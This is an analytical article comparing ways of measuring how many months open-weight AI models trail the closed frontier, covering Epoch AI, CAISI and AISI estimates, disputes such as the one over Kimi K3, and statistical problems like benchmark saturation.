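A 5% threshold is generous to the trailing model, and it makes the measured lag depend on how much testing has been done. Suppose a closed model's estimated lead over an open-weight model is 3 points. If the standard error of that difference is 2 points, the open-weight model will win about 7% of the comparisons and count as having caught up. If more testing cuts the standard error to 1.5 points, it will win only about 2% and count as behind. The measured lag grows even though neither model has changed. For the same reason, a trailing model with few test results tends to look closer to the frontier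 than one with many.

Epoch AI reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if it required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher. The four-month figure is best read as how far back one has to go before the closed lead becomes statistically clear. The six-month figure is closer to a central estimate, and it is the one to compare with results from evaluators who don't count a statistical tie as catching up. The October figure of 3.5 months counts ties, as the four-month figure does, but it covers a different period, is averaged differently, and has an interval that includes four months, so the two analyses are poor evidence that the lag grew.

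### Starting a clock on each benchmark

It is also possible to measure lags without a composite index. The evaluator takes a single benchmark and sets thresholds, for instance at every 5 percentage points. A clock starts when the first closed model crosses a threshold and stops when the first open-weight model crosses it. An invented benchmark might look like this in December:

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Clock |
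|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | January | May | 4 months |
| 35% | January | May | 4 months (same pair of models) |
| 40% | March | November | 8 months |
| 45% | June | none yet | 6 months, still running |
| 50% | October | none yet | 2 months, still running |

The first two rows come from the same pair of models, so it makes sense to count them once. Otherwise one large jump would supply most of the data. The evaluator then pools the stopped clocks from many benchmarks and tracks how their lengths change over time.

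With this method, nobody has to decide how a point on a mathematics test compares with a point on a programming test. But missing results can distort the lag. If nobody ran the benchmark on the closed model that would have crossed a threshold first, the lag is measured from a later closed model and comes out too short. If the missing model is open-weight, the lag is measured to a later open-weight model and comes out too long. The evaluator has to guess whether an untested model would have crossed first and discard the threshold if so, which requires some of the judgement the method was meant to avoid.

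The first model to cross a threshold is also more likely than most to have scored well by luck, and the more models of one kind an evaluator tests, the sooner a lucky score will cross it. So benchmarks that test more closed models than open-weight ones will tend to start counting the lag too early. Any method that defines the frontier as the best score so far, including Epoch AI's, has a version of this problem.

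### Looking back and looking forward

A stopped clock measures one gap, but it can be dated in two ways. R1 matched o1-mini's level after 4.3 months. We can call that the backward-looking lag in January 2025, because an observer at R1's release had to go back 4.3 months to find the frontier at that level. We can also call it the forward-looking lag in September 2024, because an observer at o1-mini's release would have had to wait 4.3 months for an open-weight model to match it. In the notation used earlier, the forward-looking lag is the M that satisfies

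c(t + M) = F(t).

The backward-looking lag can be known today, but unless the trailing developer has already caught up, the forward-looking lag can't, because it depends on models that don't exist yet. People planning for when open-weight models will gain some dangerous ability need the forward-looking lag.

Averaging only the recent clocks that have already stopped underestimates the forward-looking lag, because it leaves out the slower cases. Suppose open-weight developers need 4 months to reach half of all new thresholds and 12 months to reach the other half, so that the true average is 8. Six months after a batch of clocks has started, only the 4-month ones have stopped, and their average is 4. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They usually treat the time elapsed in each unfinished case as a minimum instead of leaving the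 case out. In the table above, this means recording that the gap at 45% will last at least 6 months.

Dating each clock by when it stopped avoids this bias, since every gap that closed in November is known by the end of November. But if open-weight developers stopped improving, no more clocks would stop, and the last reported lag would stay the same while the real lag grew. The daily average would show that growth.

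The two lags can also differ permanently. If the frontier gains 15 points a year and a trailing developer is 8 points below it, the backward-looking lag is 6.4 months. The developer would need 4.8 months to gain those 8 points if it improves by 20 points a year, or 9.6 months if it improves by 10. A developer whose training method had reached its limit would have a modest backward-looking lag for a while, but it would never reach today's frontier. This might be true of a developer that forgoes outcome-based RL, and a backward-looking figure cannot rule it out.

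### Finding a counterpart

AISI uses a simpler procedure for hacking ability. It runs open-weight and closed models on the same tests, finds the older closed model whose results are closest to the open-weight model's, and takes the difference in release dates as the lag. On a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The match held at all four difficulty levels, and also when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed far more tokens.

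However, the counterpart can change with the type of test. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. If AISI had stopped the runs early, it might well have matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 again. AISI treats these simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

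Sometimes there are no results for an earlier model with a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same simulation, although Sonnet 4.5 was released seven months earlier and was itself behind the frontier in hacking. V4 Pro was therefore at least about seven months behind on that test. Finding out how much further behind it was would require results for older models.

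A counterpart must also have been at the frontier when it was released. On the ECI, the closed model closest to Kimi K2.6 is Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that Google released in December 2025, and matching the two would give a lag of 4.1 months. But Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level a month earlier, so Flash was already behind the frontier when it was released. Measuring from Flash would leave that delay out of Kimi K2.6's lag.

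### Drawing trend lines

CAISI uses least squares to fit one straight line to the scores of successive American record-holders and another to those of Chinese record-holders, then compares the lines. A record-holder is a model that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines start with o1 because frontier models began to support reasoning at that point, according to CAISI's July 2026 report.

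The lines smooth out the jumps that caused trouble with Kimi K2.6, but the evaluator has to assume that progress on the chosen scale is steady. CAISI draws a 95% confidence band around each line, and any straight line that leaves the band at any point can be rejected. The band therefore shows how uncertain the line is if the trend is straight, but doesn't account for the possibility that the trend bends.

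A further complication is that the horizontal distance between two lines is constant only if they are parallel. Write the American line as a + bt and the Chinese line as c + dt, where t is the date in months. At date t, the lag is

L = ((a − c) + (b − d)t) / b.

The lag grows by 1 − d/b months each month. If the American line rose by 30 points a month (b) and the Chinese one by 24 (d), the lag would grow by 0.2 months every month, and a lag of 8 months would become 10.4 months a year later. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes CAISI's result for V4 Pro as a gap that widens over time. If that is right, "about 8 months" applies only to spring 2026.

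CAISI also matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which was released 8.5 months earlier. The two procedures agree well, but both use the same fitted scores, so an error in those scores would affect both. The error from testing looks small here. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so if V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, the frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score corresponds to about half a month.

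### Dividing the score gap by the rate of progress

The quickest conversion is to divide the score gap by the frontier's speed. In Epoch AI's May table, the frontier went from 127.64 in April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) to 159.35 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), a rise of about 15.6 points a year. With the rounder figure of 15 points a year, the average gap of 8 points is worth

8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months.

Epoch AI's headline figure for the same period is four months. At first sight the jumps in the frontier might seem to explain the difference, but on average they mostly cancel out. Imagine that over two years both staircases rise by 30 points, with the closed one 8 points higher on average. The area between them is 8 points × 24 months, or 192 point-months. We can also slice that area horizontally. It is 30 points tall, so its average width must be 192 / 30 = 6.4 months, however jagged the stairs are.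 (The ends of the period need some care, because that is where unfinished gaps drop out.)

So the difference must come mainly from the tie rule. When Epoch AI requires a strictly higher score, it gets six months, close to the 6.4 from division. The 8-point gap uses the scores as they stand, while the four-month lag counts ties in the laggard's favor, so the two figures shouldn't be combined. Dividing the gap by the lag would suggest that the frontier was advancing by 24 points a year, about one and a half times the actual rate.

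The October figures differ even more. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of about 10 points a year. At that rate, the average gap of 7 points corresponds to about 8.4 months, but the reported lag is 3.5 months. Here the missing top levels add to the effect of the tie rule.

### What happens when the scale is stretched

Division also depends on the scale in a way that looking up a date does not. To find the first closed model that matched Kimi K2.6, we only need to know which models scored higher and which lower. If we replace every score x by g(x), where g is any function that always increases, the order of the models stays the same, and so does the lag:

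g(F(t − L)) = g(c(t)) has the same solution as F(t − L) = c(t).

Five ECI points once corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a scale that doubles every five points is a reasonable alternative. Suppose we set GPT-5 at 100 on it:

| | ECI | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.64 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 | 103 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 125 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 161 |
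| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | 292 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 366 |

Kimi K2.6 still scores above GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro on the stretched scale, so its lag on release day is still 5.0 months. Dividing the score gap by the frontier's yearly gain, however, gives a different lag on each scale. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro that day, or 4.7 months at 15.6 points a year. On the stretched scale it was 167 points behind, or 11.3 months at the frontier's average gain of 177 points a year since April 2024. The frontier accelerates on the stretched scale, so this two-year average is much lower than its rate in the most recent months. Neither scale is the true one, so an evaluator who uses division has to justify the choice of scale.

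Epoch AI's daily average does not depend on the scale, because each day's lag is determined by which model scores higher. Its October average partly does, because stretching the upper end of the scale gives recent levels more weight. CAISI's trend lines also partly depend on the scale, because a frontier that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Changing the benchmarks or their weights can still reorder the models, which may change every method's result.

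Scale matters most when there is no real trailing model to look up, only an estimate of how many points a handicap takes off a developer's score. That estimate depends on the scale, but converting it to months doesn't require assuming steady progress. One can subtract the loss from the current frontier score and look up when the frontier passed the result. On 28 May 2026, a developer 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro would have scored 151.35. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the lag would have been 6.3 months.

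## How far behind are open-weight models, and why do the estimates differ?

In 2026, evaluators put the best open-weight models about two to ten months behind the closed frontier. Estimates for a single model differ almost as much. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimated a lag of 2.2 months, and CAISI estimated about 8 months. AISI found that V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on short hacking tasks. The margin of error on CAISI's score equals only about half a month, so chance cannot explain why the estimates differ. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests, and some from how the evaluators ran them.

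### Estimates from 2024 to December 2026

Late in 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released that July, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind at its release. The 16 months are a forward-looking lag, counted from GPT-4's release, and the 71 days are a backward-looking one, counted from the first closed model to score as high as Llama did. (Counting back 71 days leads to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.)

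More recent estimates often cover narrower skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested how well models reason about 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about 7 months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had launched in August, on the cyber version of the ECI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to beat particular closed models at software engineering, online research and office work.

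| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | General ability | Time taken to match a closed model | About 12 months |
| 2025 | AISI | Hacking | Closest older closed model | 6 to 10 months |
| Spring 2026 | Independent analysts | 17 varied benchmarks | A clock on each score threshold | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
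| May 2026 | CAISI | Five domains | IRT scores and trend lines | About 8 months (V4 Pro) |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | First closed model to score as high | 2.2 months (V4 Pro), 3.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Four domains | IRT scores, closest older model | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | IRT scores, closest older model | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
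| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Closest older closed model | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2, V4 Pro) |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Agentic work | Time taken to beat a chosen closed model | 4.8 months (Kimi K2.6), 6 (GLM-5.2) |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Scores on one benchmark | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to score as high | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 (Amazon Ergo) |

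Epoch AI's average lags of three to four months on its general index are shorter than most of these estimates, partly because Epoch counts a statistical tie as catching up. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at about four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Mozilla's range for the lag as three to six months. It warned that the lag might grow to nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to advanced chips and closed developers were making distillation harder. About a week later, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo.

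Whether open-weight models are catching up depends on the tests and the starting date, so reading the table from top to bottom doesn't give a reliable trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has shrunk since. On the 17 benchmarks in the table, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, and has grown since.

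Cloutier and colleagues report a steeper decline in catch-up time, which they say halves from one era of AI to the next. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to beat Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agentic era. However, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their agentic tests, and open-weight models took 6 months to beat GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 replaces Opus 4.5 in the comparison, catch-up time fell by less than a third.

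### Different tasks, different lags

An open-weight model can be nearly level with the frontier at one kind of task and half a year behind at another, so estimates of its lag depend on which tasks the evaluator chooses. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had just come out. On a set of contest mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93%, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. GPT-5 was three months old, so Kimi was at most three months behind on that test. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40% and Claude Opus 4 scored 47%. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May, so Kimi was at least five and a half months behind on those challenges.

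In hacking, too, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were further behind in AISI's long simulated attack than on its short tasks. AISI cannot tell from these runs whether the models stalled because they lacked some hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, a similar lag should appear in long projects unrelated to hacking.

On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The four-month lag in June therefore does not measure how long open-weight developers would need to reproduce those jumps.

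### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer may train on them, either by accident, because they are all over the web, or on purpose. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can also easily raise a public score by building RL environments that closely resemble the test. Both are harder with a private benchmark, where the evaluator withholds the questions.

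DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. DeepSeek's report leaves out three of CAISI's tests: PortBench, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the hacking challenges. V4 Pro trails badly on all three. Here are CAISI's scores with and without them, giving equal weight to each remaining domain:

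| Tests counted | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 84% | 75% | 71% |
| Without the hacking challenges either | 89% | 85% | 84% |

On the six tests that remain, V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek claimed. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore hardly disagree about how well V4 Pro does on any one test. Their estimates of its lag, 2 months and 8 months respectively, differ because they count different tests.

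Practice may have raised V4 Pro's scores on the public tests in CAISI's set, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 have questions that are not public. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, but OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same, 73% and 41%. Unless practice also raised GPT-5.4 mini's public score, PortBench is probably just a harder test that separates the strongest models from the rest. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though they come from a public training platform.

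The 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, offer broader evidence, with about 110 measured lags. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Training towards public tests would produce this pattern, but the private tests also differ in what they measure. For instance, all three reasoning tests are private, so we cannot tell whether open-weight models do worse on them because they are private or because they test reasoning.

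Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI requires sending the questions to its developer. If this access helped closed models reach the thresholds earlier, the lag measured on these tests is too long. The four-month difference between public and private tests is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the effect of training towards public tests than as an estimate of it.

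Developers' own announcements deserve more suspicion than independent scores on public tests, since developers choose what to report. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. At the launch of GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a public hacking test, ahead of the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That score alone would imply no lag, but Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on the many hacking benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

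### Software, prompts and hosting

An AI model's score also depends on its instructions, the software around it and the number of tokens it may use. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one contest, above the 97.1% of Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks older. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, which would have put GLM-5.2 between 89% and 94% on that contest and made it look clearly worse than Opus 4.8.

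CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, agent software and token limits. This affects the estimated lag only if the set-up suits some models better than others, and it could favour either open-weight or closed models. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But Anthropic has put a lot of work into Claude Code, the software in which Claude usually does programming tasks, so a generic agent like CAISI's may understate how well Claude performs for customers.

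Hosting is a problem mainly for open-weight models, because anyone can host them and some do it badly, whereas a closed model runs on its developer's own service. People who run private benchmarks often avoid the Chinese developers' own services, where their questions might leak, and use third-party companies that promise to store nothing. Bugs in those companies' software can make the model slightly worse in ways that are hard to detect. The scores then come out too low and the estimated lag too long, especially on private tests, which could explain some of the difference between public and private results.

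CAISI avoids the third parties by downloading the weights and running them on servers it rents, with the settings the developer recommends. To check for mistakes, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and for GLM-5.2 it also reproduced a mathematics score. The second check mattered because CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai seems to serve to customers. These checks would catch a serious fault but might miss one that appears only after hours of agentic work, because both tests consist of short questions.

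### Unreleased and unscored closed models

All the estimates in the first table measure the lag from a closed model's release, or at least from when an outside evaluator can test it. The developer has usually had the model for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4's training ended 218 days before OpenAI released it.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how much the starting date can matter. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public on 9 June. Raschka counts from Fable 5's release, so Amazon Ergo's lag was 175 days (5.7 months) when Ergo was released. If Mythos Preview was already at Ergo's level, the lag is 7.8 months counted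 from the announcement and 9.2 months from the start of internal use.

Amazon must also have had Ergo for a while before releasing it. A fair comparison of what developers have in their laboratories should measure from the end of training for both models, so that only the difference between their release delays changes the lag. American developers probably wait longer. Scaling01 suggests that their more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the lag.

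A closed model's missing test score can also make a lag look too short, but only if that model was the first to reach the open-weight model's level. The ECI had no score for Mythos Preview in July 2026, but scaling01 estimated its score at 161 from a similar index that Anthropic publishes. That was far above any open-weight model of the time, so leaving it out didn't change the backward-looking lag.

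CAISI's July evaluation may overstate how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability behind the frontier models that the public can use. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their ability. This is the right choice for measuring what the frontier can do, but the public versions keep those safeguards.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

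Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, the model had caught up with those that had defined the American frontier only weeks earlier. The evidence was two rankings from Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages, and above Opus 4.8 for general text.

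Moonshot claimed less than this, saying that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work and that none tests hacking or handling very long texts.

Other measures gave longer lags:

| Measure | Source | Kimi K3's lag |
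|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 3.1 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest closed models | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | scaling01 | 6.1 months |

Raschka counts from the release of the weights, which seems to account for eleven days of the difference between his figure and the one above it. Otherwise, the estimates again differ mainly because they use different tests. Agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, and Kimi K3 was good at both. The ECI also reflects results on FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

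The ECI figure is less precise than the table makes it look. Scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score at 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's May edition, a closed model first reached the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months, which is longer than "weeks" even at the low end.

A week after the announcement, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier but above GLM-5.2. In the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. On ExploitBench, which scores how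 severe an attack a model can develop against each of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and never achieved the most severe result. The strongest models achieved that result on about 20 of the flaws.

The two institutes gave no figure in months, and their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone. A rough minimum is possible, though. CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark earlier that month, and GPT-5.5 came out 84 days before Kimi K3, which puts Kimi K3 at least 2.8 months behind on this test. (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's first report and 24% in the joint one, so the two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable, but a shift of 3 points would not close a gap of 9.)

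In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind the frontier overall, and his median guess was six. He thought its benchmarks modestly overstated its practical ability, partly because Moonshot ran them all at maximum effort, which typically takes far more tokens than similar tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. He warned that few people had yet been able to try the model. His six-month estimate is a judgement, but it agrees well with the ECI trend lines.

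Mowshowitz also thought that Kimi K3 was further behind in pretraining than in post-training, the stage that includes RL. He cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that its pretraining was about 8 months behind, based on how well the model does mathematics without writing out any reasoning. Mowshowitz attributes part of the smaller lag in post-training to distillation. If this is right, an open-weight developer's overall lag understates its lag in pretraining, which a developer without outcome-based RL would depend on most.

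By extending the Chinese trend line on the ECI, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Moonshot's steeper trend gave December 2026. Raschka's later data suggest that the catch-up may have come sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, Kimi K3's lag had also been shorter on the Progress Index than on the ECI, so this result is not a reliable test of the forecast.

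### How well does CAISI's estimate hold up?

CAISI's estimate of 8 months for V4 Pro is among the longest recent estimates, and because CAISI is an American government agency, readers might suspect it of picking tests that favor American models. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which would rule out picking tests after the fact, but the choice of domains still matters. In an average of the nine published tests, the single benchmarks for abstract reasoning and hacking would each carry a fifth of the weight, and V4 Pro is weak on both.

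Another objection is that outsiders can't check the private tests. CAISI has promised a full description of PortBench, but has to keep the questions secret for the test to be useful. In the recalculated scores above, dropping both private tests cuts V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6 from about 8 points to 4. Most of the remaining deficit comes from the hacking challenges, where CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated its full score statistically.

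AISI's results are a useful check because it used different hacking tests. It found V4 Pro five months behind on short tasks and at least about seven months behind on a long one. These results support a substantial lag, though mostly one shorter than 8 months. For GLM-5.2, AISI's short tasks and CAISI's hacking score both point to Opus 4.6 as the closest match. CAISI's reports also don't seem intended to make Chinese models look bad. CAISI used Z.ai's preferred mathematics prompt and found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

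The scores in CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 are hard to reconcile with its lag estimates. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December, which puts GLM-5.2 about four months ahead. Yet on the seven non-hacking tests given to both models, their scores differ by about 2 points or less, and V4 Pro is ahead on two. GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, 39% against 32%, which may explain part of the four-month gap. Much of the rest could come from a change in the tests, since V4 Pro had done badly at abstract reasoning and the July report lists no test of it.

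If V4 Pro had also matched GPT-5.2 on the July tests, its lag would have been 4.4 months. The 8-month estimate is therefore sound for the tests CAISI chose in the spring, but another equally reasonable set could have produced an estimate several months shorter.

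## How reliable are lag estimates when benchmarks saturate and progress changes speed?

In CAISI's July 2026 table, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test and lost on the other eight. It won on SMT 2025, a set of 58 mathematics problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament, where it scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. That gap is fewer than two problems, and CAISI's margins of error (1.0 points for GLM-5.2 and 3.5 for Mythos Preview) are large enough to explain it. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

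SMT 2025 is saturated: the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built an index of saturation from leading models' scores in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the index uses the top five scores, and 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation. Saturation makes lag estimates less reliable because a tiny difference in score near the maximum can correspond to months of progress.

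### Why high scores carry little information

In the one-parameter model, the chance p that an AI model solves a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. When ability rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). The result of one attempt also varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in an attempt by squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second:

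information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and falls towards zero as p approaches 1. With n tasks of similar difficulty, the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 / √(n p(1 − p)). One unit of ability is about 174 points on CAISI's scale, and the frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For a test of 58 problems with one attempt at each, that gives:

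| Success rate | Information per problem | Standard error, CAISI points | Standard error, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 46 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 57 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 105 | 1.9 |
| 97.8% | 0.022 | 156 | 2.9 |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 323 | 6.0 |

A problem that a model solves half the time therefore provides as much information as about 12 problems that it solves 97.8% of the time. Repeated attempts and a mixture of difficulties change the numbers, but the error still grows quickly as scores approach 100%.

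A perfect score is even less informative, because it puts no upper limit on ability. GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems on OTIS-AIME 2025, and CAISI lists its score as 100.0 ± 0.0. The margin is zero only because there were no failures to measure. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would still get all 30 right in about 4% of single runs.

On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 is the only closed model in the table that scores higher than GLM-5.2, and its 0.9-point lead is within the error. If a statistical tie counts as catching up, this test alone gives GLM-5.2 no lag. Otherwise the lag is at least 1.8 months, counted from GPT-5.5's release, and longer if an older model missing from the table also scored 97.8%. On PortBench, its own software-engineering test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. That test alone gives a lag of at least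 4.3 months. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 overall with GPT-5.2, which gives a lag of about six months.

The SMT 2025 and PortBench results should not be given equal weight. A plain average of percentages weights them equally, and the saturated test then shrinks the gaps between the models' scores. An IRT fit largely avoids this problem, because a saturated test has little influence on the estimated ability of the models that have saturated it.

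### Faulty questions

A test can saturate below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 3 of 60 questions, a model that makes no mistakes scores 95%. An evaluator who thinks the maximum is 100% will conclude that the test can still distinguish better models.

Guessing raises the bottom of the range in the same way. For an index based on WeirdML, Epoch AI corrected for both, as it explains in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026):

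corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate).

In an invented multiple-choice test with four options, the guessing rate is 25%, the true maximum is 95%, and two models score 91% and 94%. Without correcting for guessing and the maximum, the second model's odds of success are 1.5 times the first's, a difference of 76 points on CAISI's scale, or 1.4 months at 54 points a month. The correction raises the scores to 94.3% and 98.6%, the odds ratio to 4.2, and the difference to 249 points, or 4.6 months. Almost all of the increase in the lag comes from setting the maximum at 95% instead of 100%.

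CAISI's method is less affected by faulty questions than one that uses only total scores, which can't distinguish a faulty question from a hard one. CAISI estimates each question's difficulty separately, so a question that every model "fails" because the answer key is wrong gets a very high difficulty and hardly affects any model's rating.

### From an error in score to an error in months

The lag L solves F(t − L) = c(t), where F is the frontier and c the trailing developer's score. If the true value of c is slightly higher than the measured one, the matching point on the frontier curve is slightly later, and how much later depends on the steepness of the curve there. This gives a simple rule:

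uncertainty in months ≈ uncertainty in score / frontier's gain per month.

Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives Kimi K2.6 an ECI of 151.60, with a 90% interval from 148.44 to 159.28. That interval spans 10.8 points, or 8.7 months of progress at 15 points a year, which is longer than the lag itself. Comparing the two ends of the interval with other models' scores in the table gives a similar result. At 148.44, Kimi K2.6 would have been 8.4 months behind on its release day, and at 159.28 it would have been ahead of every released closed model.

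That range is far too wide, as the interval for GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI defines GPT-5's score as 150, yet the May table gives it an interval from 146.38 to 157.62, slightly wider than Kimi K2.6's. Most of this width must come from the whole scale moving between refits, which shifts many models together and hardly changes the distance between them.

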